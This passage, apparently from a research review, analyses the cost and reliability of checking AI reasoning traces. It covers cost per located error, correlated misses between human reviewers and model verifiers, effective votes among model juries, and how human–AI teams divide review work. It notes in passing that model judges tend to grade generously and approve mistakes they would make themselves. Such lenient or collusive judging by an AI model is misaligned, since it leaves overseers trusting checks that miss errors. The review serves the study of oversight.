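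These figures still leave out the people who have to deal with the flags. A fuller measure is

cost per located error = (cost of running the checker + cost of examining its flags) ÷ errors correctly located

In the earlier example of 100 traces, 40 of them faulty, checker A raised 42 flags and located 18 errors, while checker B raised 30 flags and located 22. Suppose each checker costs 10 cents per trace, and a person earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to examine each flag.

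| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Running the checker | $10 | $10 |
| Examining flags | $420 | $300 |
| Errors located | 18 | 22 |
| Cost per located error | $23.89 | $14.09 |

Nearly all of the cost is human time. Even if checker A were free to run, checker B would cost less per located error as long as its price was no more than $2.13 per trace.

The same calculation gives a rough comparison for Hard2Verify. At $90 per solution, an expert who found all 158 first errors would cost $114 per error. GPT-5, asked about every step, raised 154 flags and located 107 errors. If it cost 40 cents per solution and each flag took ten minutes to examine, the cost per located error would be about $15. At 30 minutes per flag, it would be $44. GPT-5 is much cheaper on this measure, but the measure doesn't include any cost for the 51 errors GPT-5 failed to locate.

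### Putting a price on misses

In the 100-trace example, checker A misses 10 faulty traces and checker B misses 16. If someone can repair every faulty trace the checkers flag, A is cheaper overall when each miss costs more than $20.

Wang builds this trade-off into a single score, the expected cost per item:

expected cost = model fee + R × (items flagged or left undecided ÷ all items) + L × (errors missed ÷ all items)

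Here R is the cost of one human review and L is the loss from accepting one wrong conclusion. Wang applied the formula to 585 model-written answers to map questions, 158 of them wrong. DATUM, the system under test, has a language model translate each answer into formal statements, which a program then checks against map data. With R at $20 and L at $1,000, which Wang considers typical of business use, the results with GPT-6 Sol were:

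| Policy | Items a person reviews | Wrong answers accepted | Model fee per item | Expected cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 158 | – | $270.00 |
| Sentence-by-sentence critic | 224 | 27 | $0.009 | $53.80 |
| Review everything | 585 | 0 | – | $20.00 |
| DATUM | 211 | 4 | $0.019 | $14.10 |

DATUM's fee is twice the critic's, but both fees are negligible compared with the cost of misses. By this measure, using the critic is worse than having people review everything.

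Wang defines the "false negative" rate as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 7.5% for the critic, but the critic missed 17% of all the wrong answers. Wang's $20 review cost looks too high, because it is based on 20 minutes at $37.68 an hour, which comes to $12.56. The $20 may still be reasonable because an employer pays more than the wage, but at $12.56, DATUM's advantage over reviewing everything shrinks from about $6 per item to about $1.

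A bigger problem is that the formula assumes human reviewers are perfect. If they missed just 10% of the wrong answers they read, reviewing everything would cost $47 per item and using DATUM would cost about $40. Most of the cost of full review would then come from those misses. People in the studies described earlier often missed far more than 10%.

The formula also yields a simple test of whether to let a verifier approve traces without human review. Ignoring the small model fee, this saves money only if

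L ÷ R < traces accepted ÷ errors missed

DATUM accepted 374 answers, four of them wrong, so relying on it is cheaper than reviewing every accepted answer as long as a missed error costs less than about 93 reviews. The limit is 13 reviews for the critic. It is about seven for Grayzel's strictest rule, which required all three cheap models to pass a proof, because human graders had failed roughly one in seven of the proofs that rule passed.

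The calculation is different when good traces are rare and a person will read everything the verifier passes, as with AI-written proofs of open problems. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, count how many proofs an expert must read for each valid one that gets through. If p is the share of valid proofs, then in terms of recall and specificity

reviews per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − recall) ÷ (p × specificity)

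Nie and colleagues compared two ways of using gpt-oss-120b to check research-level proofs, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. Repeated voting on the whole proof rejected 35.9% of the invalid proofs. Their own method, in which some calls propose errors and others check each proposal, rejected 58.0%. If one proof in ten is valid, an expert would read about ten proofs per valid one without a verifier, seven with voting and five with the new method. If each proof takes 90 minutes to read, the new method would save about three hours per valid proof compared with voting. The real saving would probably be smaller, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection cutoff on the same proofs they used for the test.

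### Delay and one-off costs

Labor hours don't measure how long someone waits for a verdict. The 510 hours for Hard2Verify average less than ten for each of the 52 annotators, so the work could have taken a week or several months. Delay can matter more than wages when the right expert is busy. Researchers had supplied 30 of the problems for *ProofCouncil*, and six of the 27 resulting outputs were still awaiting feedback when the paper came out.

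Models are faster than people. The study of C# code is one of the few that timed both on the same items, and its small models usually finished in under a minute. The agents that reviewed whole pull requests took about ten minutes. A company can check hundreds of traces in parallel, so a large batch need not take much longer than its slowest trace. Voting raises the fee but adds little time, since the runs can happen at once. A debate takes longer because each round can't start until the previous one ends.

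The fee per trace leaves out the cost of setting up a verifier. At $60 an hour, the labor for Hard2Verify would cost $30,600. If a company paid for such a set to choose and tune one verifier, that would add about $31 per trace over 1,000 traces, but only 3 cents per trace over a million. Training is another setup cost. After Nie and colleagues trained the part of their system that checks proposed errors, it reached the same 58% rejection rate with a little over a quarter of the computing per proof. Whether the training saves money overall depends on how many proofs the system then checks.

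Paying experts to read a few dozen traces is likely to cost less than building and testing a verifier. With millions of traces, people cannot feasibly review every one, and the verifier's setup cost per trace becomes very small. But the verifier needs new labels as models change, because one tuned on older models' mistakes may miss those that newer models make.

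## Whether people and verifiers miss the same errors

If a person misses 30% of errors and a verifier misses 20%, both could miss the same errors in anywhere from 0% to 20% of cases. We can't narrow that range from their separate miss rates alone. If the person misses every error that the verifier misses, using both catches no more errors than using the verifier alone.

### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of errors that both checkers overlook. If m_h is the person's miss rate, m_v is the verifier's, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

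joint miss rate = m_h × m_v + r × √(m_h(1 − m_h) × m_v(1 − m_v))

The first term is the rate if the misses are independent, and the second corrects for correlation. Here r is the ordinary correlation between two lists of scores for the same errors, one for the person and one for the verifier, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch.

With miss rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the first term is 0.06 and the square root is 0.183. If r is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.06 + 0.092, or about 0.15. For 100 errors, different values of r give:

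| r | Errors both miss | Person's 30 misses that the verifier catches | Verifier's 20 misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 0 | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.76 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

With these miss rates, r can't go above 0.76, because the verifier misses only 20 errors and so both checkers can miss at most 20 of the same ones. This limit changes with the miss rates, which makes r hard to compare across pairs of checkers. A study should also report the joint miss rate, the share of errors that both checkers miss.

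### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap, a person and a verifier must check the same faulty traces. Planted errors suit this best, because a natural error that everyone missed never gets into the data, and the joint miss rate then comes out too low. With 100 planted errors, the counts might be:

| | Verifier catches | Verifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Person catches | 65 | 5 |
| Person misses | 15 | 15 |

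The joint miss rate is 15%, and the correlation r is (0.15 − 0.06) ÷ 0.183, or 0.49. With 100 errors, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 9% to 23%, so a few dozen errors would be too few for a useful estimate. Having a second person read the same traces also helps, because two people miss some of the same errors too, and their overlap can be compared with the overlap between a person and a verifier. Tired readers can distort the result, because someone who misses errors at random will show little correlation with any other checker.

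For localization, a study should also record which wrong verdict each checker gave. Suppose the error in Maya's trace is in step 2, but a person and a verifier both blame step 4. Because they agree, nothing prompts anyone to look again. If the verifier had passed the trace instead, both would still have missed the error, but their disagreement would be a reason to recheck. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses a similar measure for solving problems, testing whether a model that gets a multiple-choice question wrong picks the same wrong option as most students.

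Raw agreement is a poor substitute for any of this, because two accurate checkers agree most of the time anyway. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out, two independent checkers that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of items. They start from a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

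error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the table above, the person and the verifier agree on 80% of the errors. Independent checkers with the same miss rates would agree on 62%, so error consistency is 0.18 ÷ 0.38, or 0.47.

Agreement is even less informative when most items contain no errors. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), two automated verifiers agreed on 92.3% of 300 citations. The published rates imply that one flagged 13 citations and the other flagged 20, with only 5 in common.

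Gun (2026) proves in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* that an error every checker makes cancels out when we compare any two checkers' outputs. Gun had four models search 15,600 company filings for numerical limits in debt agreements, then changed one rule that all four followed, so that findings from attached documents also counted. The share of filings that each model flagged rose by about three percentage points, while disagreement between the models changed by at most 0.3 points.

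### How much difficulty explains

Some errors are harder to see than others, and this alone makes misses correlate. Suppose half the errors are easy, so that the person misses 10% of them and the verifier 5%, and half are hard, with miss rates of 50% and 35%. The overall rates are again 30% and 20%. Even if the misses are independent within each half, the joint miss rate is

0.5 × (0.10 × 0.05) + 0.5 × (0.50 × 0.35) = 0.09

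The person and the verifier both miss the same 9% of errors, compared with the 6% expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.16. The cause of the overlap doesn't change this miss rate for someone relying on both, but it affects the remedy. A verifier with different training might not share a particular blind spot, but it would probably still struggle with errors that are hard for everyone.

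One way to separate the two is to compare items of similar difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli used how much they disagreed to measure difficulty. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06.

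Difficulty measured this way therefore explains little of the correlation. But Kohli sorted the pairs into only three levels of difficulty, and the pairs that people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for a model. With ten levels, difficulty could still explain only 13.5% of the panel's lost accuracy, up from 6.8%.

### The same flawed explanations, read by people and models

*Critical or Compliant?* is one of the few studies to give people and models the same flawed reasoning and the same question. Each of 800 US crowdworkers saw one image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step argument that the behavior was or wasn't morally acceptable. They answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some arguments were clean, while in others the researchers removed a necessary premise, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.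 Six vision-language models did the same task.

| Argument | Crowdworkers reporting an error | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |
| Clean (false alarms) | 15.5% | – |

Omissions were the hardest type of error for people and for every model. The researchers suggest that the reason is the same for both, since an omission leaves nothing on the page to find.

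Asking again didn't reliably find the omission, because repeated runs tended to miss it in the same arguments. In a test with five runs per argument, 28.4% of runs identified the omission. If the runs had been independent, at least one of the five would have found it in about 81% of the arguments, but the actual figure was 42%.

Changing the question helped much more. With the general question that people had answered, a model found 31% of omissions. With a prompt that defined the three types of error, it found 79%, and false alarms stayed at 20%. Asking specifically about missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The weakness that people and models share may therefore depend partly on the wording of the question. Nobody tested whether the definitions would also help people.

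The study reports rates for each type of error, but not whether people and models missed the same arguments. Still, the rates imply some overlap. If the three types were equally common and models detected errors at the rates from the five-run test, people would miss 42% of errors and models 25%. If their misses were unrelated within each type, they would both miss the same 15% of errors, compared with 11% if their misses were unrelated overall, and the correlation between their misses (r) would be 0.20.

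This evidence applies only indirectly to mathematics and code. The arguments concerned moral judgments about images, and some readers may have thought a missing premise too obvious to state. In a proof, the marking rules determine whether such a gap counts as an error.

### Overlap in code and mathematics

For code, 17.9% of the CRBugBench bugs from real pull requests were missed by both Claude Opus 5 and the human reviewers. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 14.1%, so the correlation between their misses (r) is roughly 0.17. The same rough calculation for the other four agents listed earlier gives an r between 0.17 and 0.24.

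These correlations are modest, which suggests that the bugs agents miss only partly overlap with those reviewers miss. The true correlations are probably higher, because the benchmark excludes bugs that no person or agent has found yet.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper difference when agents searched whole projects. The researchers collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed in the 18 months after January 2025, then had ten models search the code as it stood that January. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs, and at most 8.1% of any run's findings matched a fix. But a panel of models judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be real bugs, and the researchers' own checks of a sample mostly agreed with the panel.

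Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input (18% of their fixes, against 8% of the agents' findings). Within a given type of bug, the findings from separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. A second run of the same agent is therefore likely to find many of the same bugs.

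This gives some reason to hope that people and agents will catch errors the other misses, but it doesn't measure how many errors both miss. Maintainers may know about a bug and leave it alone because it hardly matters. They also had 18 months of use to learn which bugs caused trouble, while the agents had only the code.

Reviews of instruction files, which set out how coding agents should behave in a project, show a similar split. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,962 valid concerns from past reviews and found that three current agents raised 1.3% to 3.9% of them. Incomplete or factually wrong content accounted for 24.6% of people's concerns and 5.4% of AI reviewers' concerns. Surface structure accounted for 2.8% of people's concerns and 19.0% of AI reviewers' concerns.

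The reviewers in this benchmark often noticed that something was missing, whereas the crowdworkers reading moral arguments usually didn't. A likely reason is that reviewers who know a project also know what its instructions should contain. If so, the overlap between human and model misses will depend on the human checker's expertise, and a result for crowdworkers may not hold for experts. The benchmark can't measure that overlap because it includes only concerns that a reviewer raised.

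No one seems to have directly measured whether people and verifiers miss the same errors in mathematics, since the main datasets use human labels as the reference. The study of interactive displays could provide a first estimate, because 125 students gave about 1,125 verdicts on grade-school solutions with planted errors. Running several verifiers on the same solutions would show how often they miss the errors that students missed, at least for simple problems.

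### Verifiers that err together

The overlap between one verifier and another is much better documented. A common way to express it is as a number of effective votes. If n verifiers have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For Kohli's nine models, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46, which is a concern for critic models because they also reason before answering.

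Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was 0.44 on a separate task in which the models had to choose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people have about twice as many effective votes as the models. That comparison favors people, because the correct label was the majority view of the same pool of annotators.

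Using verifiers from different developers may help, but the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested judges on labeling products for online shops, reports an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although it still beat every single judge. In Kohli's panel, the correlations were closer, at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

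More capable models may make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even after accounting for whether the models shared a developer. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

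Both studies mainly tested models on answering questions, but the similarity also appears in judging, where a model tends to approve mistakes it would make itself. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

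Verifiers can also share a gap in knowledge. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested twelve language models on spotting false citations. Most caught nearly all the crude fabrications, such as a conference that doesn't exist. Almost all struggled most with the same two types: real papers listed with the wrong authors, and titles that were off by a word or two. Catching either requires exact knowledge of the real paper, so a vote among these models would help little.

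### Why misses coincide

Some errors sound right, like the one in step 2 of Maya's trace, and could mislead both people and models. Confident wording can make them more misleading. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people reported an error in 50.4% of arguments with cautious wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording. These shares appear to include arguments without errors, so the confident wording may also have prevented some false alarms.

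A conclusion that looks right has a similar effect. The crowdworkers reported 55% of contradictions when the argument reached the accepted moral verdict and 82% when it reached the opposite one, but false alarms on clean arguments also rose, from 4% to 27%. People were more willing to object when they disliked the conclusion, but only slightly better at telling faulty reasoning from sound reasoning. Models behaved similarly when physicists gave them a wrong answer presented as correct. If a person and a verifier work from the same wrong reference answer, they are likely to pass the same faulty traces and object to the same sound ones.

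Other shared materials can cause the same problem. Gun had additional models read a sample of the filings in full. Of 220 filings in which all four original models had found no limit, 16 did contain one. Gun traced all 16 misses to rules the models shared, such as which passages they received and which clauses the prompt asked for, rather than to models overlooking clauses they were meant to report. A person who reviewed only the models' disagreements would not have seen these filings. In code review, if a person and a critic see only the edited lines, both can miss a bug that depends on another file.

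Judges given the same instructions can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 errors that a specialized decision model made with high confidence. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation the paper considers is that the wording of the criterion pointed clearly to one answer, so every judge gave that answer when the label was different. On one of the datasets, the repeats were no more frequent than expected.

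Training on human labels can also make verifiers miss the same errors as people. If labelers often overlook a certain kind of invalid step, a PRM will learn to give such steps high scores. People whose training is similar to the labelers' will then miss the same steps when they use the PRM, and more labels of the same kind will reinforce the bias. Labels from planted errors or from Lean wouldn't pass on this bias, though they have other weaknesses.

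Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is in PRMs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of one model, one on human labels and one on Lean-based labels, which could provide a test. Fresh readers and both copies would check the same planted errors, and researchers would measure how often the readers and each copy missed the same ones. After adjusting for each copy's own miss rate, the difference between the two copies would show how much the human labels add to the overlap.

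## When a person and a verifier together do better than either

If a person and a verifier miss different errors, they can catch more together than either would alone. Whether they do depends on how they divide the work. A team can also do better by raising fewer false alarms, by striking a better balance between errors found and false alarms, or by getting the same result in less time. A gain on one of these measures often comes with a loss on another.

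In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 traces are faulty, and checker A flags 30 of the faulty traces and 12 of the clean ones. Suppose that a person reading every trace would catch 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones, and that the person's mistakes are unrelated to checker A's.

| Arrangement | Traces the person reads | Faulty traces caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
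|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 | 28 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Checker A alone | 0 | 30 | 12 | 0.78 |
| Person reads only the flagged traces and can overrule A | 42 | 21 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Person reads only the traces A passed, and A's flags stand | 58 | 37 | 17 | 0.82 |

The usual way to save time is to send a person only the flagged traces. The person reads 42 traces instead of 100 and removes nearly all the false alarms, but never sees the 10 faulty traces that A passed and wrongly clears 9 of the 30 faulty ones that A flagged. Together they catch 21 faulty traces, fewer than either catches alone. Even a perfect reader could catch only the 30 that A flagged.

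If the person instead reads the traces that A passed, the team catches 37 faulty traces, but all of A's false alarms remain and the person adds about five more.

These figures change if the person and the verifier tend to miss the same errors. If the person would also miss all 10 of the faulty traces that A passed, reading only the flagged traces catches 28, as many as reading all 100. A team can check for missed errors by having someone read a random sample of the passed traces. A sample of 15 from these 58 would contain two or three faulty ones on average.

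### Why teams often lose to the stronger partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

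The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that another group ran using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

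Simple arithmetic also makes it harder to beat a strong verifier than to beat a person. In the earlier example of 100 planted errors, the person and the verifier both catch the same 65, the verifier finds another 15 and the person another 5. Suppose the person makes the final decision, accepts a share *a* of the verifier's 15 extra finds and keeps a share *k* of their own 5. Then

errors caught = 65 + 15a + 5k

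If the person keeps all 5, accepting any of the extra errors the verifier found beats working alone, but the person must accept more than two-thirds of them to beat the verifier. Someone who accepts 60% ends up with 79 errors found, one fewer than the verifier found alone. Accepting everything the verifier flags would mean accepting its false alarms too.

The average from this meta-analysis poorly predicts the result for any one task, because results varied widely between experiments. The tasks included classifying images and predicting house prices, and the experiments predate today's critic models. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

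### Showing the critique from the start

In the simplest arrangement, the person reads the critic's findings along with the trace. Ideally, the person confirms the real errors, discards the invented ones and still looks for errors the critic missed.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) began experiments with this kind of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Paid labelers looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either with up to eight critiques from a model or with none. In some summaries, another labeler had planted a flaw and tried to hide it. Labelers found 45% of these flaws with the critiques and 27% without them. Given standard errors of about five points, the gain could be anywhere from 4 to 32 points.

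Labelers took about as long with the critiques as without them, apart from the time needed to write up the extra findings. The summary's author judged 71% of assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labelers. Because assisted labelers made more criticisms, the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

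Most of the assisted labelers' findings came directly from the model, and the labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they used. Saunders and colleagues did not score the model's critiques alone on the same task, so although the experiment shows that critiques helped people, it doesn't show whether people added anything. McAleese and colleagues did test CriticGPT alone, and found that contractors who edited its reviews mainly removed false alarms.

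A list of findings can also stop people from looking elsewhere. In the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its points and mostly commented on the places it had listed. The researchers also gave developers a different program with a review that correctly listed every planted issue, and told them an automated tool had written it. The developers again stayed close to the listed places. This did not harm their search for planted issues because the list was complete, but they had no way of knowing it was.

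Even the perfect list of comments saved developers no time. They still had to understand each comment and check it against the code, and they were no more confident in their reviews afterwards. So when someone must read a full trace anyway, a critique may improve the result without saving time.

This kind of help seems better suited to long traces, where finding the suspicious steps takes up more of the checking time. Chen and colleagues built a tool for such traces that marks suspect steps in red and draws lines from each error to the later steps that rely on it. One participant, a mathematics student, started from the final answer in a 97-step trace, followed the red lines back, and found a subtraction in which the model had not borrowed from the thousands.

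The tool flags generously because a missed error forces the user to search the whole trace, while a false flag takes only one check to dismiss. On 13 annotated traces, it found 80% of the faulty sentences on average, but only 31% of its flags were right. At those rates, a trace with ten faulty sentences would have eight correct flags and about 18 false ones. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found only 66% of the errors, but 43% of its flags were right.

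A trial of the tool should mainly measure how well people cope with so many false flags, but the user study collected only ratings and comments. Participants spent about 50 minutes each learning the tool and examining two traces. One noted that working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool works better than plain text, but no participant did the tasks with plain text. The high ratings aren't enough to support that conclusion, because the format readers like most can be a poor one for finding errors, as it was in the study of six reasoning formats.

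### Did the summaries bias the proof judges?

The Open Proof Corpus used model assistance on a much larger scale. After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them o4-mini's summary of possible problems in each proof, such as logical gaps or missing steps. They told the model not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and more accurate.

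Nobody timed the judges with and without the summaries, and the developers in the code experiment saved no time. Both results could be right, because a judge who has to pass or fail a proof can stop after confirming one fatal flaw, while a code reviewer has to list every problem.

The summaries might also have pulled the judges toward o4-mini's opinion. To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after receiving the summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges.

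This test is too weak to support that conclusion. With several hundred proofs before the change, several thousand after it and agreement of about 84%, chance could move the difference by three or four points either way. The test would probably have missed a real shift of two points, which would amount to roughly 100 of the 5,062 proofs.

During the project, the team also added harder problems when models did well on the early ones, and replaced one of the models writing the proofs. Either change could have lowered agreement and hidden an increase caused by the summaries.

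Agreement is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because a summary can move a judge closer to o4-mini either by pointing out a real flaw the judge would have missed or by omitting a flaw, so that the judge reads less carefully. The judges reported the first effect, so if the summaries helped as much as the judges thought, agreement should have risen somewhat. It stayed flat, which may mean that the benefit was small or that something else offset it.

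Dekoninck and colleagues could have run a better test with little extra grading. Two judges graded about 500 of the proofs, and the team could have shown the summary to one judge, chosen at random. A coordinator who didn't know which judge had seen it could then have settled the disagreements. Planting some errors that the summaries left out would have shown whether the judges stopped looking for errors beyond those listed.

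In experiments where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, the judges graded without summaries so that the model couldn't influence both the choice and the grade.

### Committing to a verdict first

Having people record a verdict before they see the critique also limits the critic's influence. They read the whole trace without a list to narrow their attention, then decide whether the critique is a reason to change their verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier research in which asking people for an initial decision made them less likely to rely too much on an AI's advice.

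The arrangement can't save time, because the person does the full job and then reads the critique as well. People may also defend a verdict they have already written down and reject a correct critique. In the formula above, *k* would probably rise and *a* would fall, which is a net loss when the verifier finds many more errors than the person does.

Researchers can use this design to compare the person, the critic and the team. They score the person alone on the first verdict and the team on the second, and they run the critic separately to get its score. The changes between the two verdicts also show how often people accept correct critiques and how often they accept false ones. But a second look might improve some verdicts even without a critique, so a control group should reconsider its verdicts with no help.

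### Sending people the uncertain cases

A verifier's confidence can also determine which items go to people, whether or not it reported an error. Jain and colleagues tested this in one of the few recent experiments to measure people, a verifier and the two together on the same material. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was factually accurate. More careful human raters supplied the reference labels.

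The verifier split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a rating. It did this 50 times per sentence and took a majority vote. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the vote. The human checkers were 475 crowdworkers, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings from them.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
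| Verifier | 87.7% |
| Verifier, with crowdworkers' majority vote when its confidence was 0.62 or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowdworkers seeing evidence the verifier had found | 91.3% |

The routing worked because the verifier was least reliable where it was least confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the verifier was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3%. A team can therefore beat a verifier that is better than people overall if the team can identify the cases where people are better.

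Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it was among the best for these same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. Other cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the verifier, so the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

The gain took a lot of labor, however. The crowdworkers corrected about 30 more of the verifier's verdicts than they made wrong. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, that took about 60 hours, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. Routing also has the same limitation as reading only flagged traces, because people never see the mistakes in what the verifier doesn't pass on. About 125 of the verifier's roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences that it rated with high confidence and that people therefore never checked.

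The last row of the table shows how much the form of assistance matters. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms, which differed in how much of the verifier's work people saw. Showing the verifier's explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. This is a particular danger with the routed sentences, which the verifier most often gets wrong. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped people when the verifier was right, without hurting them when it was wrong.

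For a mathematical trace, the equivalent might be to show a recomputed value or the exact statement of a theorem without naming a faulty step. In Maya's trace, the tool could show the sentence about pens and notebooks next to "n = 2p" and leave the judgement to the reader. Nobody seems to have tested this, or to have run a similar trial that asked people, a verifier, and the two together to name the first error in a trace.

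### A jury of models with human review

Several verifiers can also vote, with people settling the cases where the verifiers disagree. This concentrates human effort on cases where at least one verifier must be wrong. People never review unanimous verdicts, so the usual failure is an error that every verifier misses, as happened with some of the company filings described earlier.

MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, used more human review when it graded models' proofs for the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each graded every proof. If their grades were close, the lowest one counted, because model judges tend to be generous. Otherwise, each judge saw all three evaluations and graded again, and the lowest new grade counted. The MathArena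 team then reviewed every proof by hand, with the judges' explanations available.

| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

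The percentages are consistent with a total of 168 points per model, or four attempts at each problem. If so, human review changed the jury's total by at most one point for any of these models. Dekoninck and colleagues take this close match as evidence that the automated grading was accurate.

But the reviewers weren't independent of the jury. Many proofs for the two geometry problems ran to pages of algebra, and for these the reviewers assumed that the jury's members had together found every relevant issue. They mainly checked that each proof lost the same number of points for the same issue. Human review of these two problems, a third of the exam, therefore couldn't reveal an error that all three models had missed. On the other four problems, reviewers could look for such errors, but the explanations may have narrowed their search.

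The table is better evidence about the individual judges. Gemini and Claude graded two of the three models much higher than the jury did, and the reviewers who read their reasons agreed with the lower grades. GPT-5.4 by itself came as close to the reviewed totals as the jury did, so most of the jury's accuracy may have come from one member and from the rule of taking the lowest grade.

People seem to have contributed more before the grading than after it. Gemini had drafted the marking schemes from reference solutions, and several drafts were so rigid that they excluded small variations on valid approaches. The team rewrote large parts of most of the schemes. Even then, small wording problems misled the judges and caused many of the disagreements between the automated and human grades. Reviewers' time may therefore be better spent improving the marking schemes than checking grades.

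### Practice and feedback

Most experiments on human–AI teams give people little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 items and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on which answers were right.

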